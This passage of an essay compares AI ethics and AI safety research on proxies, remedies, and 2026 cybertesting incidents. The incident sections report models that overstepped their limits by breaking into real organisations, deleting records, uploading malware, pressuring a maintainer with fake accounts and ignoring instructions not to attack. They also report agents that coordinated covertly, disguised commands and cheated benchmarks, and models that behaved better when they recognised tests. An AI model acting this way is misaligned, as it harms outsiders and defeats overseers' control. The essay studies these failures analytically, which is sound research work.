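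New York's regulators took a similar view. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they told UnitedHealth that the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not", and that it should show the algorithm wasn't biased or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the score was only one of many inputs, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. An industry analyst likewise asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how the hospital used it. That is a fair question about a single hospital, but the doctors in the study had corrected almost none of the bias, so UnitedHealth was placing responsibility on people who provided little protection.

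### What each remedy assumes

Fairness scholars mostly propose the first five remedies in this table, and alignment researchers the last three.

| Remedy | What it assumes | If the system searches for loopholes | If the company doesn't want a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better label | A better record exists and the developer will use it | Weak, because the new label is also a proxy | Fails |
| Outside audit | Auditors get access and someone acts on the results | Weak if the system can recognise a test | Needs legal force |
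| Participation by those affected | They can see the harm and have power to change the system | Can reveal harm, but often late | Fails if the company only consults them |
| Legal liability | Victims can prove harm and the company can pay | Encourages care, but comes after the harm | Works |
| Refusal to deploy | People can do without the system | Works, except for harm during testing | Works if someone else can impose it |
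| Learning goals from human feedback | People can judge the results well | Partial, because approval is also a proxy | Fails |
| Human oversight | Overseers have time, information and authority | Weak if the system can hide what it does | Fails if overseers can't overrule the company |
| Slower development | The extra time leads to better safeguards | Delays the danger | Works only if someone enforces it |

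#### When the system searches for loopholes

A new label worked so well partly because the cost algorithm couldn't look for loopholes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) recommends that developers collect several possible labels and compare them, because they can easily miss a label's bias when the test data share it. This is good advice for a predictor, but the developer of an agent would also have to ask what the agent could do to raise each measure.

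Learning from human feedback still relies on a proxy, and a system can recognise what people want and ignore it, as OpenAI's o3 did. Großmann quotes another example from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Human oversight was already difficult with the Uber car, which did not conceal its behavior. People who only watch a machine lose concentration, and Kroll and colleagues conclude that they generally make poor backups. A capable agent could make oversight harder by hiding its cheating, and Großmann cites evidence that monitoring also becomes less reliable when agents have information about it. Audits have the same problem. In one experiment, models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety tests, which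 suggests that exposure to information about testing can inflate a model's score.

Großmann also cites mathematical proofs that no general procedure can certify a sufficiently complex system as aligned in every situation. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and they don't rule out checking a narrower system. A company could, for instance, limit an agent to a short list of approved actions, although this would make the agent less useful.

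Refusing to deploy a system is a more reliable fix because it doesn't depend on measuring the system correctly. But it doesn't cover testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Slower development would cover testing too, but only while the slowdown lasted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk from AI, wants development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. Großmann replies that alignment will never be finally solved, because people's values, the other systems in use and the incentives around them keep changing. That doesn't show that extra time would be useless.

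#### When the company doesn't want a fix

A company that profits from a proxy can decline to relabel it, choose whose feedback to learn from, and overrule its own safety staff. It can even pass a fairness audit. Overdorf and colleagues point out that Uber could give drivers of every race equal access to rides and equal pay while keeping everyone's pay low.

Participation has a mixed record. Wikipedia let its volunteers test, adjust and relabel the data for a system that scores edits, and Kroll and colleagues say this resolved many biases and errors. But they cite a study of the American AI industry that found companies usually consulted people late, looked mainly for commercially useful concerns and rarely asked non-users.

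People harmed by a system sometimes defend themselves without permission. When the navigation app Waze sent traffic down quiet streets, residents reported false road closures to divert drivers. Overdorf and colleagues want researchers to develop more tools of this kind, which they call Protective Optimization Technologies. People harmed by a system can use Goodhart's law to their advantage by deliberately corrupting the data it relies on. But false closures push the traffic onto other streets, perhaps ones whose residents are less organised.

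Some safety practices work inside a company because they serve its interests. Large internet firms agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and delay new features if a service exceeds the limit. The rule works because outages lose them money and customers. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, even in the long run, the pressure has to come from outside.

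Courts can provide part of the fix. Raji and Dobbe complained in 2020 that concern about screen addiction among young people had not changed how companies behaved. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury also found Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the same young woman. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), but both companies have appealed. That sum is trivial for either company, so the verdict will matter mainly if it survives appeal and similar verdicts follow.

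Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose internal information. UnitedHealth, which helped researchers correct one algorithm, is fighting a lawsuit over another, nH Predict, which the plaintiffs say it used to deny care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major challenge and made the company hand over information about nH Predict.

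Liability works less well when nobody knows whom to sue. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes dividing legal responsibility for a biased hiring tool by asking what risks the vendor could have foreseen and how carefully the employer checked the tool before adopting it. New York's approach for insurers is simpler. The state will hold them responsible for biased pricing or underwriting decisions even if someone else supplied the tool, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. That gives insurers a reason to question their vendors. But courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time, so a company might escape liability for a loophole that nobody foresaw.

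A court can also stop a system altogether, without relying on the government's goodwill or a better label. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that profiled people for possible benefit and tax fraud, because the law violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Dobbe notes that the court criticized the law for giving no information about which facts could justify a high risk score.

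Of the remedies in the table, an enforced ban holds up best against both a system that searches for loopholes and a company that resists correction. But it leaves the original task undone. A hospital forced to drop its cost score, for example, would still need to decide which patients get extra nursing.

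## Do failures of today's systems support predictions of catastrophe?

People who want to stop the development of advanced AI are asking for a much bigger sacrifice than a hospital makes when it drops a score whose harm has been measured. Their case is based on a forecast, and part of their evidence is that present systems have failed in smaller ways. Some critics of this inference say that present systems often don't work, so it is odd to fear their power. Others accept that AI may become very capable, but argue that a system that fails at small jobs won't be given big ones. Several serious incidents in 2026 are relevant to both arguments.

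### Systems that don't do their job

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who debate whether a system is fair or aligned often don't ask whether it works at all. Some systems attempt something impossible, such as reading criminal tendencies from a face. Others have faults in their design, break down in conditions their developers didn't expect, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The sepsis predictor that fell well short of Epic's own accuracy figures would be one example.

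They also draw on earlier research into why people overestimate these products. The label "AI" invites inflated claims, even though many of the tools public agencies use under that name are simple models built from hand-written rules. One study of policy discussions found that policymakers often define AI by how humanlike a system is, and concluded that this could lead to more realistic problems getting lower priority.

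Applied to extinction, the objection is that forecasters have believed sellers' claims about what AI can do. That is a good reply to forecasts based on marketing. But a tool that doesn't work can still do great damage, as the false report about the merchant ship nearly did. The argument for catastrophe also concerns the most capable systems, such as an agent that finds security holes. These have little in common with the typical products in a survey of what agencies have bought, such as a set of eligibility rules, except that both are called AI.

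The most capable systems have also changed a great deal since 2022. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Small jobs before big ones

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an objection that doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as normal technologies even though both transformed society. Narayanan's slides on the paper separate the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the adaptation of people and organisations to them. There is a big gap between models and products, and a model's test results don't establish whether a product is useful. A jump in capability may therefore change little outside the laboratory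 for years.

In a well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can game their instructions, but they think this story leaves out all the smaller jobs at which such a machine would already have failed. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

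The history of self-driving cars supports this argument, but it also shows that people can die before an unsafe company loses its place. Uber, which had a bad safety record, sold its self-driving unit in 2020, after the fatal crash in Tempe. Its more cautious rival Waymo went on to expand.

The argument holds only if a system's behaviour in small jobs is a fair guide to its behaviour in large ones, someone is monitoring it who can refuse to give it larger jobs, and any failures during the trials are survivable. Alignment researchers mostly dispute the first condition, because a capable system might behave well only while it is being observed. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for during development and after release.

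### What happened in 2026

Developers test a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In seven runs, Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents in September 2026.

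Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model almost never questioned this assumption, and it deleted some of the company's records. An unnamed research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but carried on in most replays of the same situation.

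Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model then reached a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the run with clearer signs that this was false, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

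Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results from the incident without the work that led to them, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. But an automatic scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of them for closer review, so 481 million is the wrong denominator for calculating how often a model misbehaves when it has internet access.

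The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

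Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more facts showing that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

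Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

The break-in at Hugging Face was on a different scale. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, quotes an account of METR's investigation by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They had worked out a general way to cheat on any task in their test, whereas Cotra had expected them to be stealing the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent pretended to run one command while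 running another, mostly in small and fairly obvious trials. So Anthropic's finding that its models neither coordinated nor hid anything doesn't hold for agents in general.

#### METR's verdict on catastrophic risk

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

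This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access when it assessed a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

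### A determined agent or a careless company

People who already expected a catastrophe see these events as an early stage of it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and sacrificed themselves for the group. Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. On this reading, capable agents pursued their tasks past limits that people had taken for granted, and the open connection merely gave them a real target.

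Others see a failure of ordinary security. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that it had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It also hadn't realised it needed to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI, four days after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, ran the test without better live monitoring and internet controls.

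The case against the companies includes not just a few wrong settings but also secrecy about incidents, which deprives everyone else of a warning. Moody reports that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI seems to have known for many months without saying so.

Gebru thinks that talk of rogue models lets companies escape blame. But in July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, a view it revised in September. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic says the faulty test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside partner. For a company that sells the model, blaming a partner's test environment is far less damaging than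 blaming the model. Since either explanation can suit a company, we can't decide which is right by asking which one suits it.

Both explanations of what happened are true, because either a sealed network or a model that stopped when it saw signs of real people would have prevented the harm. They differ more in the predictions they support.

| Situation | If the agents' conduct is the main problem | If carelessness is the main problem |
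|---|---|---|
| Companies seal their test networks | Agents harm fewer outsiders but keep trying to get out | Incidents largely stop |
| Different models take the same badly built test | Some attack much more often than others | They behave much alike |
| Agents do ordinary work online | They also overstep limits there when a task gets hard | They rarely do, unless a firm sets them up badly |

There is already some evidence on the second row. In Anthropic's recreation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the test was the same, the difference must come from the models, which suggests that the incidents were not solely due to bad settings. Even 30% is a high rate for a model that companies are supposed to be able to trust.

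The third row matters most for the future, but there is much less evidence on it. Anthropic believes this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, since breaking into a second system is a smaller step for a model already told to break into one. But models have also gamed their instructions on sales emails and software tasks that didn't involve hacking, so it wouldn't be surprising if they sometimes overreached in ordinary work, probably by doing something like falsifying a sales record rather than breaking into a system.

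### How the objections have held up

Agents that can organise in their hundreds to attack a company are plainly strong enough to do serious harm, so the claim that these systems are too weak to matter is no longer tenable. METR makes the much narrower claim that limited capabilities keep the risk of catastrophe low, which becomes less reassuring with each more capable model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

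Raji and colleagues' central point still holds, though. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company because of the company's name, a basic failure that would lose a human security tester the contract. The incidents show that a system can be powerful and unreliable at the same time. They also do nothing to improve the simple scoring tools that courts and welfare offices use, so people harmed by those tools have no reason to worry less about them.

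The evidence better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Tests revealed the failures and institutions responded, which is evidence that people can restrain the technology. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

But the trials harmed outsiders, and luck was part of the reason they did no more harm. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One kind of automatic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

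Good test results are also becoming harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays of its incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often.

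The argument from small jobs is weakest inside the AI companies. A hospital has reasons to start cautiously with an agent, and it can refuse to buy one. An AI company can use a new model for its own research without persuading any customer. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use, where outsiders have the least say over what a model may do. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that institutions decide how much power an AI system gets, but in this case a few competing firms make that decision.

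These incidents strengthen the evidence that capable systems will find harmful ways to pursue a goal, but they don't show that gaming a test leads to extinction. Even the ingenious Hugging Face agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incidents provide less evidence about whether people could stop such systems. Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an instruction not to attack and some OpenAI agents disguised their commands, which is worrying, but people did shut the tests down. The incidents also provide no direct evidence that humanity could not recover from a larger failure.

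Cotra's remark about being more than halfway to a takeover is also an impression, since nobody knows how to measure that distance. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has taught the models to game them, which would make the scores another bad proxy, in this case for safety.

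Optimists extrapolate from present systems too. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as one reason to think its latest ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned in some hidden way. It also lists limitations of its case, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If that happened, earlier models would be a poor guide for optimists and pessimists alike. A critic who refuses to draw conclusions about future systems from present ones has to reject this kind of reassurance as well as the warnings.

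### What would change people's minds

Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that some readers came to agree with them after being disappointed by GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they ask how reliable people's evidence can be if a single product release changes their view of where AI is heading. The same caution applies to a single alarming incident. They also point out that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. The most useful observations are therefore those the two sides would predict differently.

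It would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor if agents with long, clean records in modest jobs went on to cause grave harm in larger ones, through behaviour that nothing in their records had suggested. It would also count heavily against them if organisations gave agents wide authority despite bad records. One such case could be bad luck or bad management, but several in different industries would suggest that success in small jobs doesn't provide the protection Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

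People who expect a catastrophe should become less worried if several generations of more capable agents overstepped their limits less and less, in situations they couldn't distinguish from real work. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's recreation could be the start of such a trend. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Nobody yet knows how they would behave if they took it to be real.

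Some people who predict catastrophe might reply that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to take over. That could be true, but then no amount of good behaviour would count as evidence of safety, and their forecast would rest much more on theory than on the failures of present systems. Evidence about how models reach decisions, as well as what they do, could still help. Anthropic tried to examine the internal workings of Mythos 5 and found weak evidence that what the model wrote sometimes didn't match its internal state.

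Scholars who doubt that AI works would need to see independent trials in which agents did ordinary jobs reliably, with results anyone could check. Such trials would not settle the argument about catastrophe. They would show that the agents deserve more trust than Raji and colleagues gave the systems of 2022, and would give companies a reason to give them more important work.

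## Where the two communities agree

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety argue with each other much less in their papers than in interviews and open letters, mainly because their papers hardly mention the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied 3,555 papers, divided almost equally between the two fields, and found that 95.4% don't engage substantially with the other field. The few papers that do often make the same points about measurement.

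### How the papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it addresses the other field's positions and on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low, which sorts the papers into four categories.

| Category | Addresses the other field directly | Combines both fields' concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
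|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | No | Yes | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confrontation | Yes | No | 1.48% | 0.34% |

They checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group. At first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the final agreement figure doesn't come from an independent check. The confrontation figures amount to 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, so scoring a few papers differently would change the ratio noticeably.

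Confrontation can also involve serious argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of confrontation include the objection by Raji and colleagues that fears of losing control of AI are based on the assumption that the systems work.

The disengaged papers are weak evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't measure motive, and someone writing about noisy sensor data has no reason to bring up fairness. On the other hand, their collection leaves out social media, forums such as LessWrong, and most public statements, which is where the two sides mostly fight.

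A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted the arguments of the 163 engaged papers into 15 themes. The most common was that safety claims "must earn evidential authority", meaning that nobody should accept a system as safe just because it passed an evaluation. The model found this theme in 53 of 71 ethics papers and 70 of 92 safety papers, or about three-quarters on each side. Nobody compared this sorting with an independent human judgement, but the quoted passages support it. For example, papers on both sides question construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues observe that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they are meant to measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, which are tools for reading a model's internal state, and found that a probe meant to detect whether a sentence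 is true might only detect whether it contains a negation.

Both fields also study how AI can learn human values, though a shared topic like this can be where they disagree most. About a tenth of disengaged papers deal with reward models, compared with a quarter of bridging papers and more than a third of confrontational ones. The bridging papers typically use a safety method to work on an ethical question, such as whose values a chatbot should follow. The confrontational ones tend to express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single training target.

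### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of content, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also found that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

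They also conclude that a few people connect the two fields, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. This part of the case is weaker, because the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the tendency of any research network to form around prolific authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminated all the paths through the top 1%, but it did the same in the randomised networks.

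The two groups rarely write papers together, so their agreement about proxies probably doesn't come mainly from collaboration. But it isn't fully independent, because both groups know Goodhart's law and some ethics scholars, such as Thomas and Uminsky, cite alignment research.

### Four claims about proxies

Both fields hold that a stated objective never captures the whole goal. Thomas and Uminsky regard every metric as a stand-in for what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly assume, in their model, that a robot's objective omits something its owner values. The claim holds for almost anything a hospital or government would want, though not for a chess program, whose goal really is to win. The fields differ more over whose goal it is. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, safety researchers tend to see the problem as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask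 whose interests the objective represents.

Researchers in both fields also warn that good average performance can hide harm. The hospital score predicted costs accurately but ranked sick Black patients too low, and in METR's tests o3 cheated rarely on one set of tasks but often on another. A developer could break down results by group, as fairness researchers do, and by situation, as safety researchers do, though finding a rare failure that affects a small group takes a great deal of data.

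A third shared claim is that tests on fixed data miss what happens after release. On the ethics side, Ibrahim and colleagues, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, argue that such tests can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perceptions and behaviour. On the safety side, Amodei and colleagues listed the difference between training and real-world conditions as one of their original five problems. Ethics researchers have since studied this difference too, because a system that treats groups equally on its test data may stop doing so when the population changes. Trials in real use would help, unless the system recognises that it is being tested.

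Finally, researchers in both fields think that commercial pressure favours convenient measures. Passi and Barocas watched a car-loan business settle on credit scores, mostly because of cost and the available data. In alignment, Russell gives the example of a recommender that maximises clicks, which are easy to count. About one in seven of the engaged papers discusses the effect of competition on safety precautions. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, these papers largely agree that competition undermines such precautions, and disagree mainly about whether companies and governments can make a credible deal to prevent this.

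The obvious remedy is for someone outside the company to choose or check the measure. Among papers that bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 safety papers discuss public oversight but only 1 of the 21 ethics papers does, even though ethics researchers have long experience with audits. Among the confrontational ethics papers, 7 of 26 discuss it. The numbers are small, but the ethics researchers who engage with safety and care about oversight seem to be mostly those who reject the safety field's framing. One reason could be their dispute with safety researchers over who is responsible for a bad proxy.

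### Social harms that add up to a catastrophe

Someone can accept all four claims and still think extinction very unlikely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect the two fields more closely by arguing that the social harms that ethics researchers study could lead to an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster. The alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

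The main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can get into critical networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on how to respond. Riots follow, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

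No single AI system plans this or could cause it alone, so the argument doesn't rely on two of the most disputed claims in the usual case for existential risk, that a system will pursue a harmful goal of its own and that it will resist correction. But it still depends on the damage being permanent, which is its weakest point. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. Those connections explain how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

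Kasirzadeh also does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to look for them. Without some idea of where they are, it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one with many serious but manageable problems.

The link to faulty proxies is weaker than it first appears. Kasirzadeh lists the hospital study among social risks but acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and it is hard to see how a biased care score would help bring down power grids. The 2040 scenario depends more on crime, propaganda and unemployment. Recommender systems provide the clearest connection, since a system that keeps adapting to hold people's attention could gradually damage their shared sense of what is true.

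The policy proposal is easier to accept than the forecast. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor AI's effects in different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. The proposal also includes central oversight of the most advanced AI. An ethics researcher could support the sector bodies without believing the forecast of collapse. Some would still dislike the reasoning because it gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about discrimination, which is bad enough in itself.

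### Attempts to join forces

Häggström's case for an alliance is more political. He sees ethics and safety researchers as natural allies against accelerationists, people such as the investor Marc Andreessen who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. He borrows an argument the blogger Scott Alexander made in December 2022, when users were tricking the newly released ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander argued that companies didn't know how to control their AIs, so neither people who wanted less racist AI nor those afraid of being killed by it would get what they wanted.

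That is a good argument about control, but control would help only if companies used it to reduce those harms. Häggström also reports that Torres, Gebru's co-author, distrusts the proposed alliance. Torres expects safety researchers to join the accelerationists' race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström concedes that the leading companies' behavior partly supports this view, since they profess concern about safety while racing ahead.

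Häggström's essay shows how hard it is to reconcile the two sides. He calls on them to unite, but he also speculates about the psychological reasons why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk, and accuses Gebru and Torres of deceptive quotation. More usefully, he suggests that safety researchers talk less about future generations in public debate, since people alive today would also die in a catastrophe.

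Bristow and colleagues think that many of the people involved don't fit either camp. They recommend testing disputed claims together and encouraging "surprising validators", people who say publicly when the other side is right. They also suggest that governments give different teams responsibility for different risks, so that nobody has to rank them all first. They report that some ethics researchers want safety researchers to concede in return that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could concede this without giving up any of their arguments.

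#### Sociotechnical safety

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argue that a purely technical agenda can't deal with the dangers of advanced AI. They want safety researchers to study the institutions and incentives around a system as well as the software. Lazar had also co-written the essay that ranked extinction below other risks, and he evidently saw no contradiction between that ranking and working on safety.

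In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford that brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the meeting, Lazar came away convinced that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also finds significant overlap in what the two groups want from AI and proposes research topics based on it. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not include sociotechnical safety as a separate category in their study, because they thought the term's practical meaning was still unclear.

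Roytburg and Miller want conferences to create joint tracks with mixed review panels, and they want researchers doing fairness audits to use methods from safety research for examining the inside of a model. They praise the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

They also want shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist manipulation by users while treating different groups fairly. Such a test could reveal conflicts that separate tests miss. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, noted that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models' predictions against marginalised groups. A shared benchmark would still be a proxy that developers could game.

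#### Joint statements

The clearest recent case of joint action is Not for Private Gain (April 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. More than 30 people signed it to oppose a plan to transfer control of OpenAI's work on AGI from a charity to a for-profit company. According to Fortune, the signatories included Hinton and Russell, two of the best-known people warning about existential risk, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper.

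Mitchell criticised the 2023 pause letter for promoting a story about AI that suited its sponsors. The 2025 letter was about whether a charity could give up legal control, so people could sign it without agreeing on how powerful AI would become. That is probably why it could attract people from both sides.

In an August 2025 follow-up letter, more than 100 signatories asked OpenAI to be more open about its restructuring. Encode (2025) reports that the organisers included a coalition of Californian nonprofit, philanthropic and labour groups. Their involvement widened the alliance beyond AI researchers, but it doesn't show how many ethics scholars supported the letter.

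Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with people they strongly disagree with. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI transforms the world within a decade. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) then set out what the two sides both believed. They agreed that AI would probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, but that high scores would not mean AI could do the corresponding jobs. They also expected AI to remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for work that demands very high reliability. The dates may not hold, since models had largely solved many of 2025's hard benchmarks by the end of 2026. But although the two sides disagree about much else in AI's future, both accepted that benchmark scores are an unreliable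 proxy for the ability to do a job.

### The case against bridging

Some people think this cooperation would favour the richer side. *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, discusses the suggestion that "AI safety" is more a community than a concept, and that this well-funded, well-connected community increasingly sets the terms of public debate. If so, ethics researchers who call their work safety research might gain influence but have to adopt that community's priorities.

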